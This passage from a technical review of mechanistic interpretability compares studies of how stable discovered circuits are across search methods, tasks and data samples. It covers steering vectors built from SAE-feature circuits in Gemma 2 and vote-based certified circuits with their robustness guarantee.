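### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies reach opposite conclusions about function, but they tested different circuits in different ways.

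| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word after a repeated sequence | Indirect object identification |
| What changed | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven choices by the analyst |
| Search method | ACDC, with one threshold per model | Six scoring methods from the EAP family |
| Circuits compared | Nearly all recover at least 80% of the model's accuracy | From 10 to 10,000 edges, with average accuracy from about 51% to 95% |
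| Test of function | Accuracy on other conditions | Whether circuits are right on the same prompts |

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that one search method can find different working circuits for a simple task, and that most of the differing edges are useful in every condition. This does not extend to changes in sentence structure. Wu and colleagues found a circuit that reversed the answer when they moved it to another template. These findings are compatible with Mahale's, which show that reasonable settings can lead to very different reports, many of them from circuits that do the task badly.

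The tests of function also measure different things. Two circuits can both be highly accurate on another condition yet make different mistakes, and a low kappa does not establish that their mechanisms differ. For a more direct comparison, researchers could select only accurate circuits of similar size, run them on the same prompts and compare their full output probabilities. They could then swap parts of one circuit into the other, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their extra edges.

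### Components, neurons and steering vectors

How stable a circuit looks depends on the size of its units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. Each circuit contained the top 10% of units, which were either whole components (attention heads and feedforward networks) or single neurons inside the feedforward networks. The researchers then measured how much of a typical example's circuit consisted of units that appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples.

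With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. Random circuits would score close to zero on both, because each unit would appear in only about 10% of examples.

The component circuits were stable partly because they were similar for every task. Component circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Disabling a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's component circuit. Disabling a task's own neuron circuit did far more damage than disabling another task's. An analyst who used only large components would therefore get repeatable results but learn little about the particular task.

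Changing the search method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different rule for passing importance back through the network. For the same task, component circuits from the two methods had an index of 0.23, less than half the index for circuits that one method found on two different tasks. The results of attribution methods for DNA networks differed in a similar way.

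Circuits with different edges can still lead to nearly the same intervention. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits from SAE features in several layers and uses them to make steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activity to change its behaviour. It joins two features if both are active on the same text and their decoder vectors point in roughly compatible directions. Each layer's steering vector is the average of the decoder vectors of the circuit's features in that layer.

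The researchers built circuits for Gemma 2 2B from two random draws of example texts. The table compares the two draws for vectors meant to reduce toxicity and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's stated opinion.

| Behaviour | Jaccard index of edges | Jaccard index of features | Cosine similarity of steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.765 | 0.861 | 0.898 |
| Sycophancy | 0.579 | 0.622 | 0.969 |

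The effect on the model's behaviour was also nearly the same for both draws. Some of this stability follows mathematically from the shared features. If two circuits have equal numbers of features, all perpendicular to one another, a feature overlap of 0.861 gives average vectors with a similarity of about 0.92, so shared features can explain the toxicity result. For sycophancy, the same calculation gives only 0.77, so the features that differed probably pointed in similar directions. This resembles the basis ambiguity in SAEs, where different latents can describe the same space.

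The vectors do not always stay similar when the circuit changes. In another experiment, the researchers kept the sycophancy examples fixed and drew new contrasting examples of the same kind. The new circuit's edges had an index of 0.200 with the original's, the vectors had a similarity of 0.446, and the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014. An analyst who plans to use a circuit for steering should compare the vectors and their effects as well as the edges.

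### Keeping only the parts that recur

One remedy is to repeat the search on many subsets of the data and keep only the parts that almost always appear. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) present a way to do this that works with any search method. In their main tests on image models, they deleted each example with a probability of 60%, searched for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept a component if they were confident it would appear in more than 95% of such searches, and ruled it out if they were confident it would be absent from more than 95%. They classed the other components as undecided and left them out of the circuit.

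The voting gives a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, a decision to include or exclude a component would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of deleting an example. With τ at 0.95 and p at 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59, but each search then uses about 1% of the data, so the dataset has to be large.

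On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and were about half the size. When the researchers repeated the search with unusual or altered images of the same objects, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with their original versions than ordinary circuits did. They also tested the method with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, where the certified circuit for indirect object identification needed 12.9% of the model's edges for perfect accuracy and the ordinary one needed 30%.

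The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the search method, the metric or the model's training seed. Strict voting can also remove useful parts. If two edges can carry the same information and each search picks one at random, each edge appears in about half the searches, so the certified circuit contains neither. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a looser rule, keeping edges that appeared in at least two of their three runs, and accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points.
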